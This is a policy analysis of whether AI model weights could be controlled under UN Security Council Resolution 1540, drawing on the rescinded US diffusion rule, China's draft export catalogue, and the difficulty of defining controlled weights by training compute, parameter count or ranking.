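# Treating AI model weights as controlled items: accounting, security and export control on the model of Resolution 1540

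## Model weights, Resolution 1540 and the attempts to control weights so far

Model weights are the learned numbers, stored as a file, that determine how a trained AI model behaves. Anyone who has the file can run and change the model. Governments have long required exporters to get permission before sending certain machines, chemicals and microbes abroad. Since January 2025, the United States and China have each drawn up rules that would put the weights of some AI models under the same kind of control. The United States has since removed weights from its controls, and China's rules were still a proposal in November 2026.

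Some models might significantly help people make or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, which is one reason to control their weights. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) already obliges every state to account for, secure, physically protect and control the export of "related materials", meaning listed materials, equipment and technology that could be used to make or deliver such weapons. Diplomats wrote these duties with uranium, nerve-agent precursors and pathogens in mind, so extending them to AI would mean working out what each one requires when the item is a file.

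### What weights are, and what a holder can do with them

A large language model is a long chain of multiplications and additions with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The numbers start out random. During training, a program feeds in a stretch of text, has the model predict what comes next, measures the error, and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this over trillions of fragments of text. Later rounds of training reward useful answers, which turns the text predictor into an assistant. Nobody chooses the individual values or can tell what the model knows by looking at one of them. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, gives a short legal definition of weights as numerical parameters that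 make the results of some operations count for more than others.

The size of the file is the number of parameters times the number of bytes each one takes up. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, two of the largest Chinese models, have at least 2 trillion parameters each, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). At two bytes per parameter, a common format, 2 trillion parameters take up 4 terabytes. Storing each parameter less precisely, in one byte, halves that to 2 terabytes, usually with a small loss of quality. Either version fits on a drive small enough for a coat pocket. Running the model is harder because the parameters must be held in the memory of a group of specialised chips, so someone who steals the file but has no access to such chips gains little.

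Most people never handle the weights of the models they use. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and runs the model on its own computers, while users send requests through an app or a programming interface and receive only the answers. The developer can log, screen or refuse a request, close an account, or later change the model for all users. It has none of these controls over someone who runs their own copy, whether of an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download, or of a stolen closed-weight model. That person can run the model on any machines they choose, for as long as they like, without the developer seeing how they use it.

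Anyone who holds the weights can also avoid or weaken the model's safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that check requests and answers on the developer's servers, so a thief who copies only the weights does not get them. Others are refusals that the developer trained into the model. These are stored in the weights and copied with them, but the holder can weaken or reverse them with further training, which can take far less computing than training the original model. A regulator who wants to know how a set of weights could be misused therefore has to assess the model without its safeguards, which may be much more dangerous than the version the developer offers to the public.

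### What Resolution 1540 requires

The Security Council adopted the resolution on 28 April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to the peace. Council decisions under Chapter VII bind every UN member whether or not it agrees, while a treaty binds only the states that join it. The Council was worried about terrorism, and the preamble cites the risk that non-state actors may acquire, develop, traffic in or use nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A footnote defines a non-state actor as a person or entity not acting under the lawful authority of any state.

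Paragraph 1 forbids states to support such actors in getting these weapons, and paragraph 2 obliges states to outlaw the attempt. Paragraph 3 turns from people to things, and it is the one that matters for weights. It does not mention non-state actors at all. States must control related materials in order to prevent proliferation generally, and to that end they owe four duties, which the text letters (a) to (d):

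- **(a) Account for and secure.** A state must have measures to keep track of the items and keep them safe while someone is making, using, storing or moving them. In practice that means knowing what exists, who has it and where it is, and noticing when some of it goes missing.
- **(b) Physically protect.** The text asks for "appropriate effective physical protection measures" and adds no detail. For nuclear material the usual means are guards, locks, fences and alarms.
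- **(c) Police borders and brokering.** Customs and police must be able to detect and stop illicit trafficking. The duty extends to brokers, the middlemen who arrange a sale without necessarily ever owning the goods.
- **(d) Control exports.** A state needs laws on export, transit, trans-shipment and re-export, checks on the end user, controls on services such as the financing and transport of a shipment, and criminal or civil penalties for breaking the rules.

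The words "appropriate" and "effective" recur in all four, and the resolution defines neither, so each state decides for itself what they mean in practice. Paragraph 4 set up a committee to report to the Council on implementation and called on states to send it a first report within six months, but the text gives the committee no power to inspect anything. The Council "decides" that states shall have export controls, but in paragraph 6 it only recognises the usefulness of national control lists (the lists of items that need permission to leave a country) and calls on states to develop them when necessary. A government that left weights off its list would therefore be ignoring a recommendation at most. The preamble also says that preventing proliferation should not hamper international cooperation in technology for peaceful purposes, a caution that would soon become relevant to any rule on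 AI.

### The American rule: published, shelved, then repealed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), or BIS, made the first attempt to put model weights on a control list. BIS is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls on dual-use items, which have both civil and military uses. Under a 2018 statute, Commerce keeps a control list that gives each item an export control classification number (ECCN). Sending a listed item out of the United States, passing it from one foreign country to another, or transferring it within a foreign country may require a licence.

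BIS published its "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" (the diffusion rule) on 15 January 2025, five days before the change of administration. Its stated effective date was 13 January, and companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. The rule set new limits on advanced chips and created ECCN 4E091, which covered the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models but not published weights. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's survey, describes a three-tier licensing scheme that exempted the closest allies, presumed approval for a middle group, and presumed denial for countries such as China.

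The control also reached weights that had never been in the United States. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), as reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's AGORA archive, a model of the listed kind became subject to US rules, whatever its destination, if a facility abroad had produced it with US-controlled chips. A note extended this to foreign-made versions that someone had later trained further or compressed. BIS evidently saw that a holder could otherwise escape the control by changing the file a little.

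None of this ever operated, because Commerce announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, that it was rescinding the rule. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) records that Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement staff not to apply it. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls*, BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with regulatory requirements and undermined US diplomatic relations. Nvidia, the chipmaker, had complained that it would manipulate market outcomes. These are objections to the scheme as a whole, and much of the pressure came from companies that sell chips. Nothing in Nextgov's account suggests that BIS objected to controlling weights as such, so the rescission is fairly weak evidence about how a control on weights alone would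 fare.

The announcement did not repeal the regulation, and the legal position was odd for the next eighteen months. In one version of its press release Commerce said it had "announced" a rescission, and in another that it had "initiated" one. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the department should have submitted the announcement to Congress. On 12 May 2026 GAO found that the rescission was still only a plan, and Commerce had conceded that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the department completed a rulemaking. But GAO concluded that the blanket policy of non-enforcement was already a rule, because it lifted licensing duties from everyone subject to them, and that Commerce had to submit it to both houses of Congress and the Comptroller General before it could take effect.

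BIS had by then begun a formal repeal once, sending a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrawing it about two weeks later, according to the regulatory blog Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Commerce also sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June 2026 requiring it to get a licence before foreign persons could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, but had revoked the letter by early July, as the Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Centre's weekly trade bulletin (2026) noted.

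The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The new rule mainly concerns foreign data centres that rent out computing power to companies with headquarters in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. It states that BIS never enforced the diffusion rule's regulations. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists ECCN 4E091, the entry for weights, among the deletions, along with the provision on weights produced abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, also reports that the entry was deleted and adds that some of the chip provisions survive. The new rule took effect on publication, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise it.

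ECCN 4E091 was thus law for about 22 months but never took practical effect, so there is presumably no record of applications, refusals or disputes to show later drafters whether it worked. Washington is still concerned about weapons, but that concern now centres on hardware. BIS justifies the November rule partly on the grounds that rented computing power could be used to train models for developing more effective weapons of mass destruction. In its May 2025 guidance, which Akin summarises, BIS warned that exporting advanced chips, or giving certain other help with training a model, may need a licence when the exporter or helper knows that the model will be used for such weapons.

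### China's draft catalogue

On 16 October 2026, a month before the American entry disappeared, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, which proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of those banned from export or requiring an export licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) counts 23 entries on AI, five on biomedicine and 12 on solar power. One of the AI entries would require a licence to export the core technologies of very large or top-ranking models, such as weights, source code and architecture. Like the American rule, it would exclude technology that is already public. It would also exclude letting foreign customers use a model through an online service, but installing the model on infrastructure abroad would count as an export.

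The ministry's stated purpose overlaps with that of Resolution 1540. Its spokesperson, quoted by The Straits Times in a Bloomberg report, spoke of misuse by non-state actors or malicious entities. But the spokesperson described the harm as attacks on critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems, and did not mention nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The announcement's biomedical entries include an outright ban on exporting techniques for gain-of-function modification of pathogens (genetic changes that give a microbe new abilities, such as spreading more easily). Akin's summary does not link the control on weights to that ban, so a model that could explain such techniques would need a licence only if it was big enough or ranked highly enough.

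China issues the catalogue under its foreign trade law and its regulations on technology imports and exports, neither of which, Akin notes, is part of the country's regime for dual-use items. China has used the catalogue in commercial bargaining before. According to The Straits Times, it added algorithms in 2020 after the United States threatened to ban TikTok unless it sold its American business.

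The comment period closed on 15 November 2026, and Akin's account, posted five days later, still describes the catalogue as a proposal. Since 16 October, however, the announcement has required anyone exporting a listed technology to register with the Ministry of Commerce first, including for deals already under way on that date. The requirement applies to transfers of ownership, licences for foreign entities to use the technology, and takeovers that put Chinese technology under foreign control. It lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

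### Which of the four duties these attempts reached

All the attempts so far were export controls, so they did the most to meet duty (d). The diffusion rule had nearly everything that paragraph 3(d) describes, including controls on re-export, conditions on the end user, and penalties under the statute behind the rule. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic only imposed a licence requirement. China's catalogue would also add a licence requirement, and the interim registration already lets the ministry see transfers before they happen.

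These measures do much less to meet duty (c). The diffusion rule warned cloud companies that they risked abetting an illegal export if they helped certain foreign customers train a listed model, and told them to ask whether the customer meant to send the model abroad. This is perhaps the closest any of the measures came to policing middlemen. China revised its procedures for holding suspect shipments at customs in the same week as Announcement 48, but they cover dual-use goods, and a file sent over a network does not pass through customs.

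The diffusion rule addressed securing and protecting the weights, which falls under duties (a) and (b), only as a condition of export. It let companies headquartered in the favoured countries take weights to many other places without a licence if they stored them in a facility that met parts of BIS's guidelines for approved data centres. The condition applied only to the exported copy, so it placed no duty on a developer that kept its weights in the United States.

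The diffusion rule included an accounting duty in an exception for chip manufacturing. Exporters had to track how many controlled items entered and left each facility and update the records at least every six months, but the exception did not cover weights. China's register comes closer to accounting for weights, but it records only transactions, so a developer could make fifty copies of a model inside China, or have one stolen, without any entry appearing in the register.

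## Whether model weights count as related materials

The four duties in paragraph 3 apply only to "related materials", which the UN Security Council defined in a footnote to the resolution. An item must meet three tests. It must be a material, a piece of equipment or a technology. It must be covered by a relevant treaty or arrangement, or be on a national control list. And it must be able to help someone design, develop, produce or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means of delivering them.

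The weights of a weapons-capable model (one that can materially help someone make or use such weapons) probably pass the first test and certainly pass the last. The middle test is harder because it depends on what governments list. Only two governments have written an entry for weights, and neither has one in force now.

### Whether a file of numbers is "technology"

Weights are not materials or equipment in any ordinary sense, so they could count as related materials only if they were technology. The resolution does not define technology, but export control regimes do, and their lists separate it from software. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, defines software as a collection of programs, meaning sequences of instructions for a computer. It defines technology as the specific information needed to develop, produce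 or use a product. If weights were software, a strict reader could say that the resolution leaves them out, since it mentions only materials, equipment and technology.

A weight file does not fit well under either software or technology. It contains no instructions; a separate program, often a short one, reads the numbers and does the multiplications. It is also odd to call the file technology, meaning information needed to make something, when nobody can read it. BIS classified weights as technology, which is what the E in 4E091 stands for (software entries have a D). *The Parting Blow*, a commentary on the diffusion rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, accordingly refers to weights made abroad as "non-US technology". China's draft puts source code in the same entry as weights, in a catalogue of technologies only, so Beijing evidently uses "technology" broadly enough to include software.

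The strict reading would also have an awkward result for undisputed items. The Australia Group, through which 42 countries and the European Union harmonise export controls against chemical and biological weapons, lists software for DNA synthesisers that can design working genetic elements from sequence data. Under that reading, the resolution would oblige states to control the synthesiser but not the software that makes it dangerous. Christer Ahlström's *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2007), an appendix to the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, notes that the negotiations left no published record of the kind that lawyers use to interpret ambiguous texts.

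### Whether weights "could be used" for the weapons

The third test depends only on what an item could do, not on why anyone made it or what its owner intends. Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, suggests instead that the resolution seems to exclude dual-use technologies altogether, because its provisions refer to things with the specific purpose of spreading these weapons. That is true of "means of delivery", which covers only unmanned systems "specially designed" to deliver them. The definition of related materials has no such phrase. If it did, it would exclude fermenters, which can produce vaccines or grow anthrax, and most of the other items on the Australia Group's lists.

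Taken literally, the test excludes very little, since even a laptop or a chemistry textbook could be used to design a weapon. It does exclude items on a control list that have nothing to do with these weapons. China's draft, according to Akin, would also restrict translation software for ethnic minority languages and ban exports of the technology for making silicon wafers 70 micrometres thick or less. Neither would be a related material, even though both would be on a control list.

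Disputes over weights would concern weaker models. Punzi notes that in late 2023 OpenAI rated its models as low risk for weapons of mass destruction, meaning they provided about as much information as a search engine. Such a model "could be used" for these weapons in the same sense that a library could. A sensible regulator would ask whether the model adds anything to what is already available, but would have to set that threshold itself because the resolution has none.

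### Which lists count

No treaty lists model weights. The Chemical Weapons Convention has schedules of chemicals, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty covers fissionable material and the equipment for processing it. The chemical and biological conventions do forbid states from helping anyone, in any way, to acquire the weapons, so a government that knowingly gave a weapons-capable model to a biological weapons programme would violate that prohibition. But the prohibition applies to the act of helping, and does not seem to make a file stored on a company's server "covered by relevant multilateral treaties".

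The "arrangements" are the informal export control regimes, whose members agree on common lists and apply them through their own laws. Ahlström points out that the resolution does not name the treaties or arrangements it refers to, or specify which national control list would determine its scope. He concludes that the definitions may raise more questions than they answer. The Australia Group is obviously relevant, as are its counterparts for nuclear goods and missiles. The relevance of the Wassenaar Arrangement is less certain because it deals with conventional arms, though much of its dual-use list would also be useful to other kinds of weapons programme.

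None of these regimes lists model weights. One could argue that the Australia Group already covers some of them, since its controls extend to technology associated with listed pathogens and equipment. If a model can guide a user through producing a listed agent, perhaps its weights contain the controlled technology in another form. But the group's technology controls exempt information in the public domain and basic scientific research, and models learn mostly from public text. No one can identify which weights encode the know-how, either. The argument would be much stronger for a model trained on unpublished production data from a controlled facility.

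That leaves national lists, where the two entries drafted so far raise different problems. BIS listed weights under 4E091 for reasons of regional stability and added an anti-terrorism control for some destinations, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. It did not use the US list's separate headings for nuclear non-proliferation or for chemical and biological weapons, although the White House mentioned help with weapons of mass destruction when it announced the rule. China's catalogue is even less connected to non-proliferation, because it is not part of the country's dual-use regime and much of it protects commercial know-how in fields such as solar power and cell therapy.

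A government's reason for listing an item seems not to matter. The definition depends on whether the item is on a list and what it could be used for, and does not mention why the government put it there. Paragraph 6 of the resolution describes control lists as useful "in implementing this resolution", which could be read to imply that only lists a state keeps for that purpose count. But the "could be used" test already removes irrelevant items, and a further test of motive would let a government escape the duties by giving a different reason for the same entry.

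If that is right, the weights of some American models were related materials from January 2025 until November 2026. BIS never enforced the entry, but the definition requires only that an item be on the list. During that time the United States would have had a duty to account for the weights and secure them at home, as well as to control their export, though there is no sign that the government thought it had this duty.

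### Who is bound when one state lists weights

The definition refers to items "included on national control lists". If the United States restored its entry for model weights and no other country followed, whether weights counted as related materials would depend on which countries' lists the definition means.

The reference to "national control lists" may mean that each state looks at its own list. This suits the structure of the resolution, since paragraph 3 is about domestic controls and paragraph 6 encourages every state to develop a list. A listing would then bind only the state that made it, but it would do more than most export officials probably intend, because a government that listed an item to license its export would also have to account for, secure and protect it. Under this reading, however, each government would choose the extent of its own obligation. It could avoid the duties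 by never listing weights, or end them by repealing the entry, as the United States has just done.

The wording also allows a much broader reading. The phrase "national control lists" is not limited to a state's own list, so an entry on any state's list might make an item a related material everywhere. Kenya would then have to account for any copies on its territory of a model that only the United States had listed. Governments probably would not have accepted this in 2004. Ahlström reports that when the Council let the wider membership comment on the draft that April, a majority of the delegations had reservations about fifteen states legislating for everyone else. They are unlikely to have let a single trade ministry do so through a technical annex. The resolution would also cover everything on every national list, and its scope would change whenever any state changed its list.

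The words about national lists would add almost nothing to the earlier words about treaties and arrangements if an item became a related material only when states broadly agreed that it was one. This weakens the sceptical argument that an entry on one national list binds nobody.

In practice the first reading would probably prevail, even among governments that preferred the second. Ahlström notes that the resolution provides no sanctions for states that fail to comply. Each state also decides which controls are "appropriate", so a government that had not listed weights could always say that no controls on them were appropriate.

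### The case that the resolution is about physical goods

Nobody appears to have published an explicit proposal that model weights are or should be related materials under the resolution. Existing proposals are about AI in general, and most focus more on weapons that contain AI than on AI that helps people make weapons.

Punzi argues that the Council should broaden the resolution to explicitly cover AI's effect on the development and spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and should issue guidelines for implementing the change. Part of her case concerns autonomous systems choosing targets for these weapons. Her worry that new technologies lower the technical barriers to making them is more relevant to weights. She also describes generative AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction in itself, because of what disinformation can do to a society. That would stretch the resolution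 far beyond its three categories of weapon, and a government that wanted to control weights would do better to leave that argument out.

Nicolini takes the opposing view in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*. She also wants new law on AI but denies that the resolution's present text can supply it. She mentions an unattributed argument that AI could count as a related material and rejects it, saying that the category has always meant things like precursors, toxins and specialised equipment. She adds that states have never treated AI systems as covered by the resolution, which concerns physical proliferation.

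The appeal to practice has some merit. In its 2010 opinion on Kosovo, the International Court of Justice accepted that the later practice of UN bodies and affected states can help interpret a Council resolution. But the claim about physical goods is too strong. The definition includes technology, and Nicolini's own account of the resolution's scope includes technological expertise relevant to developing the weapons. The regimes the definition refers to have long dealt with know-how that crosses borders without a shipment. The Australia Group (2025) discussed controls on such "intangible technology transfer" at its plenary in Sydney, and its members returned to the subject a year later. Nicolini also ignores the definition's reference to national lists, to which a government can add items that nobody considered in 2004.

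Her subject also differs, because she says she is treating AI as a threat in its own right and leaving aside its use in nuclear, chemical or biological programmes. Her main case is the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone used in Libya in 2020. A model that helps someone synthesise a nerve agent would pass the "could be used" test, but a drone's targeting software would pass only if it also had some application to those three kinds of weapon.

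Her better point is practical. She writes that, even on a generous reading, the resolution would lack the tools to regulate things that people can send across a border instantly without setting off any existing means of detection. This objection concerns how well the duties would work for weights, so it would still apply if the Council added weights to the definition.

### Listing through an export control regime

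The most obvious way to remove the doubt about coverage is for an existing regime to list weights, which would require every member's agreement. A listing does not bind members as a treaty would. The Australia Group chair's statements repeat that participants keep sovereign control over their own licensing. But the resolution's definition includes whatever a relevant arrangement covers, and does not limit this to the arrangement's members. If the Australia Group listed weights, there would be a good argument that the four duties applied to weights for every UN member, including China and Russia, which do not belong to the group.

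States outside the regimes would resent that. Ahlström records that non-participants had long accused the regimes of putting non-proliferation ahead of trade for peaceful purposes, and that the treaties' full memberships had been reluctant to recognise the regimes' work. He found it notable that the preamble to the Council's resolution welcomed the regimes' efforts.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a study of how governments could check compliance with an international halt to such research, calls Wassenaar's 2013 controls related to "intrusion software" the closest precedent for multilateral export controls on a category of software. Encryption software has been on the list for longer, but it was carried over from Cold War controls. Intrusion software is code that gets past a computer's defences to extract data or change how the machine runs, and Wassenaar's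 members were mainly worried about commercial spyware being sold to repressive governments. They listed the systems and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

The European Union added the entries to its own list at the end of 2014. In the United States, BIS proposed a rule in May 2015, but security researchers and software companies strongly opposed it. Finding and fixing software flaws means writing code that exploits them and sending it to colleagues, often abroad, and the wording on technology seemed to require a licence for much of this. BIS shelved its proposal, and the US government returned to Vienna to renegotiate the entry. In December 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from the technology controls, and narrowed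 the software entry to tools that command and control the intruding code. BIS did not publish a rule implementing the revised controls until October 2021, almost eight years after the original agreement.

Weights would be easier to describe in one respect, since a weight file is a definite object, while an exploit can be a few lines in an email. But the episode suggests that reaching agreement in Vienna can take less time than fixing the agreed wording. The members settled on wording before they had heard from most of the people it would affect, and then spent four years repairing it. An entry for weights that didn't properly account for academic research or safety testing could need similar repairs.

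Consensus may also have become harder to reach in the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members include both Russia and the United States. The Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions changes to entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, but none on AI. The next plenary is due in December 2026. In 2023 and 2024, Spain, France, the United Kingdom and the United States each added advanced quantum computers to their national control lists after Wassenaar members had not agreed on an entry. They could also add model weights to their national lists.

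The Australia Group is the more natural forum for controlling weights that could help with chemical or biological weapons, and it has started discussing AI. The Australia Group (2026) met in Paris from 8 to 12 June 2026 and, according to its chair, "discussed emerging technology including artificial intelligence and noted both its benefits and risks". The chair's 2025 statement says the same. Members updated their lists of chemical and biological items in both years, but neither statement mentions an entry for AI. The next plenary is in France in mid-2027.

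An entry on the group's lists would apply well beyond its 43 participants, because many other countries copy the lists into their own law. Formal adherence is rarer. Albania and Montenegro declared it in 2025, the first states to do so since Kazakhstan ten years earlier. A model whose only relevant capability was nuclear design would also need an entry in the nuclear suppliers' regime.

### Listing by one government

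A single government can list weights quickly and by itself, and paragraph 6 of Resolution 1540 invites states to draw up such national lists. BIS listed weights in January 2025 with an interim final rule, a form of regulation that can take effect before the public has commented. China gave the public a month to comment on its draft.

A state can remove an entry as quickly as it adds one, as the deletion of 4E091 showed. Under the most plausible reading of the definition, the resulting duties would bind only the state that listed the weights. Few countries have companies that train the most capable models, so this limit matters less than it might seem to. If the United States and China both listed weights and accepted that doing so triggered the resolution's other duties, the resolution would cover most developers of such models. Either government can also apply its own export law to foreigners,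 as the diffusion rule did for weights made abroad on US-controlled chips, but such rules don't depend on the resolution.

A government that wants to avoid argument could also say in the entry itself that it is listing weights to implement Resolution 1540. That would meet the objection about motive and give other states an example to cite when they discuss what "related materials" covers.

### A new resolution

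Only the Security Council can settle the question for all states. A new decision under Chapter VII could define weights directly and specify whose control lists count, but the drafters would have to write "decides" wherever they meant to create a duty. The decision would need nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States.

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 by consensus on 28 April 2004, seven months after President George W. Bush asked for it in a speech to the General Assembly on 23 September 2003. The United States negotiated the text with the other permanent members and gave up a clause that would have authorised states to seize weapons in transit. The negotiation was fast, helped by the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the exposure in 2003 of the network through which the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan sold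 nuclear technology. Nicolini sets out both an amendment to the resolution and a separate resolution on emerging technologies, but expects technologically advanced states to resist the amendment and thinks a new text could take years.

The Council has had opportunities to change the definition but has not done so. When it extended the 1540 Committee's mandate for ten years in 2022, it called on states to keep up with rapid advances in science and technology. In March 2023, the deputy ambassador of the UAE Mission to the UN cited that call and warned the Council that non-state actors could misuse AI to acquire weapons of mass destruction. He called for governments and technology companies to develop safeguards together, but did not propose new wording.

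In August 2025, South Korea asked the 1540 Committee to consider whether its matrix, the template on which it records what each state has done to comply, was still adequate, according to the United Nations summary of the meeting. The committee last revised the template in 2017. Adding a line on AI would not change the law, but it would prompt every government to say whether it controls weights. In 2025, under Panama's chairmanship, the committee also produced a voluntary reference guide on national export controls, according to the UK government's *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*. The committee could use such a guide to suggest an entry for weights without a vote on the definition of related materials. Even this would require a functioning committee. Three days before the committee's annual briefing in March 2026, the Security Council had not yet appointed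 a new chair, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026).

China's position is probably the best guide to how a negotiation would go. Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation* (2026) reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told that briefing that AI, gene editing and synthetic biology could be misused for proliferation and that the world needs frameworks to regulate them. In the same speech he opposed the abuse of export controls in the name of non-proliferation. Seven months later his government proposed its own export control on weights. Beijing might therefore accept a duty on every state to secure the weights of dangerous models but refuse any text that appeared to endorse American licensing. The United States has just removed weights from its control list, so it would have to be persuaded that they should be controlled at all.

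## Describing which weights are controlled

A government that wanted to put weights on a control list would have to specify which ones. Most exporters classify their own goods and face penalties if they get it wrong, so they need an entry based on properties they can check in the item itself. The US entry for advanced chips, restated in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), is based on such properties. It covers any chip with a "total processing performance" (roughly, speed multiplied by the precision of the arithmetic) of 4,800 or more, and some slower chips with high performance density. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here’s what you need to know* cites an estimate of 15,832 for Nvidia's H100. A manufacturer can calculate the score from the chip's specifications, and the score is the same whoever buys the chip.

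An inspector can check few properties of a model from its weight file alone. Anyone who opens the file can count the parameters, but the weights don't show how much computing the training took. Finding out whether the model could help with a weapon requires running and testing it. The American entry relied on training compute, China's draft adds size and ranking, and the leading developers judge their own models by capability.

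### Training compute

ECCN 4E091 covered the parameters of closed-weight models trained with 10^26 or more operations. According to Faegre Drinker, the rule defined parameters as any value learned during training, such as the weights a model multiplies by and the biases it adds.

A common approximation puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of one. A model with 500 billion parameters would therefore reach 10^26 operations after about 33 trillion tokens. Training it on 30,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their theoretical speed would take a little over three months. The developer has these figures in its training logs and can classify its own model in minutes. Anyone who gets the weights from someone else and wants to transfer them has to rely on the figures the developer reports.

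The count included later training such as fine-tuning, so a developer could not avoid the control by stopping just short of the threshold and finishing the training under another name. The entry allowed models built on published weights a further 10^25 operations or 10% of training before the result became a controlled item. The two figures are about the same for a published model that took 10^26 operations to train.

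That allowance is generous if the concern is weapons. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code). The same approximation puts its training compute at about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. Someone could therefore have trained a large published model on biology with four times the compute used for Evo 2, and the resulting weights would still have been uncontrolled.

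Other loopholes in the threshold are harder to close. A developer can use a very large model to generate training examples for a smaller one, which then gains much of the large model's capability with a fraction of the computation. A drafter would have to decide whether the large model's operations count towards the small one's total and, if so, how to divide them when one large model has been used to train twenty others.

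A fixed compute threshold also becomes a worse measure of capability as training methods improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate held, a developer could match the performance of a model trained today with 10^26 operations by using about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in two years' time. The government could lower the threshold every year, but the entry would then cover a growing number of ordinary models.

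### Where the 10^26 figure came from

ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, traces the threshold of 10^26 operations to President Biden's 2023 executive order and notes that California's SB 53 also uses it. Transformer quotes a draft of the diffusion rule, dated 10 December 2024, that justifies the threshold by saying government experts agreed that the next generation of models, trained with that much compute, would significantly reduce the barriers to activities threatening national security, specifically mentioning non-experts developing weapons of mass destruction. This was a forecast about general-purpose models that mostly did not exist yet, and the draft used a round number as a proxy for them.

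The published rule repeats the concern about weapons, but the Bureau of Industry and Security illustrates it with a different kind of model, one trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences. The bureau says such a model could give non-experts protocols and help with troubleshooting. These specialised models are usually small. Evo 2, one such model, used about 2% of the compute that would have brought it under the entry, so the entry would probably not have covered the bureau's example.

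The 2023 order set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than its threshold of 10^26 for models in general. Neither the diffusion rule nor China's draft included the lower threshold. Adding it would be the easiest way to improve either text, though it would also cover many models that design enzymes or predict the effects of mutations and have no obvious use in weapons.

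### Size and rank

According to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), a model qualifies under China's draft entry for the core technology of large models if it took 10^26 operations to train, has 2 trillion parameters, or has reached a "global leading" level. A note defines that level as ranking in the world's top ten.

For now, only the parameter trigger affects Chinese developers. As of 20 October 2026, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the compute trigger of 10^26 operations, and ChinaTalk, citing the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the largest at roughly 2 × 10^25. ChinaTalk counts four models released since mid-2024 that are above the parameter trigger: Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, Moonshot's Kimi K3, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B.

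The last of these models can be far over one threshold and far under the other because it has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses only about 95 billion of them for any one token. This design, called a mixture of experts, divides the model into many parts and sends each token through a few of them. If its developer trained it on 35 trillion tokens, training would take about 2 × 10^25 operations, counting only the active parameters. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would need 5 × 10^26. Chinese companies are short of chips and have good reason to choose a design that needs less compute, so a compute threshold makes their models look weaker than they are.

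An inspector with the file can easily count a model's parameters, but developers can also choose the number to avoid control. ChinaTalk points out that laboratories could aim just below 2 trillion. Before Kimi K3 the largest Chinese models had 1.6 trillion, according to AAP's *Chinese startup unveils world's largest open AI model*, so a developer could build a model a fifth larger than those and still stay under the threshold. It could also split one model into two files that call on each other, unless the entry counted them together. It is unclear how many developers would do either. The Straits Times reports that Alibaba announced plans in September for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, which suggests that it is not trying to stay under the threshold.

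The ranking trigger is much less precise. The note refers to evaluations by mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms, in China or abroad, and to overall performance, specialised capabilities, how often customers call the model, safety, training efficiency "or others". ChinaTalk observes that the note names no ranking body and that the existing ones often disagree, and warns that counting calls could bring in weaker but popular models. A modest model could also need a licence because it was cheap to train, as could a model that ranked among the ten safest.

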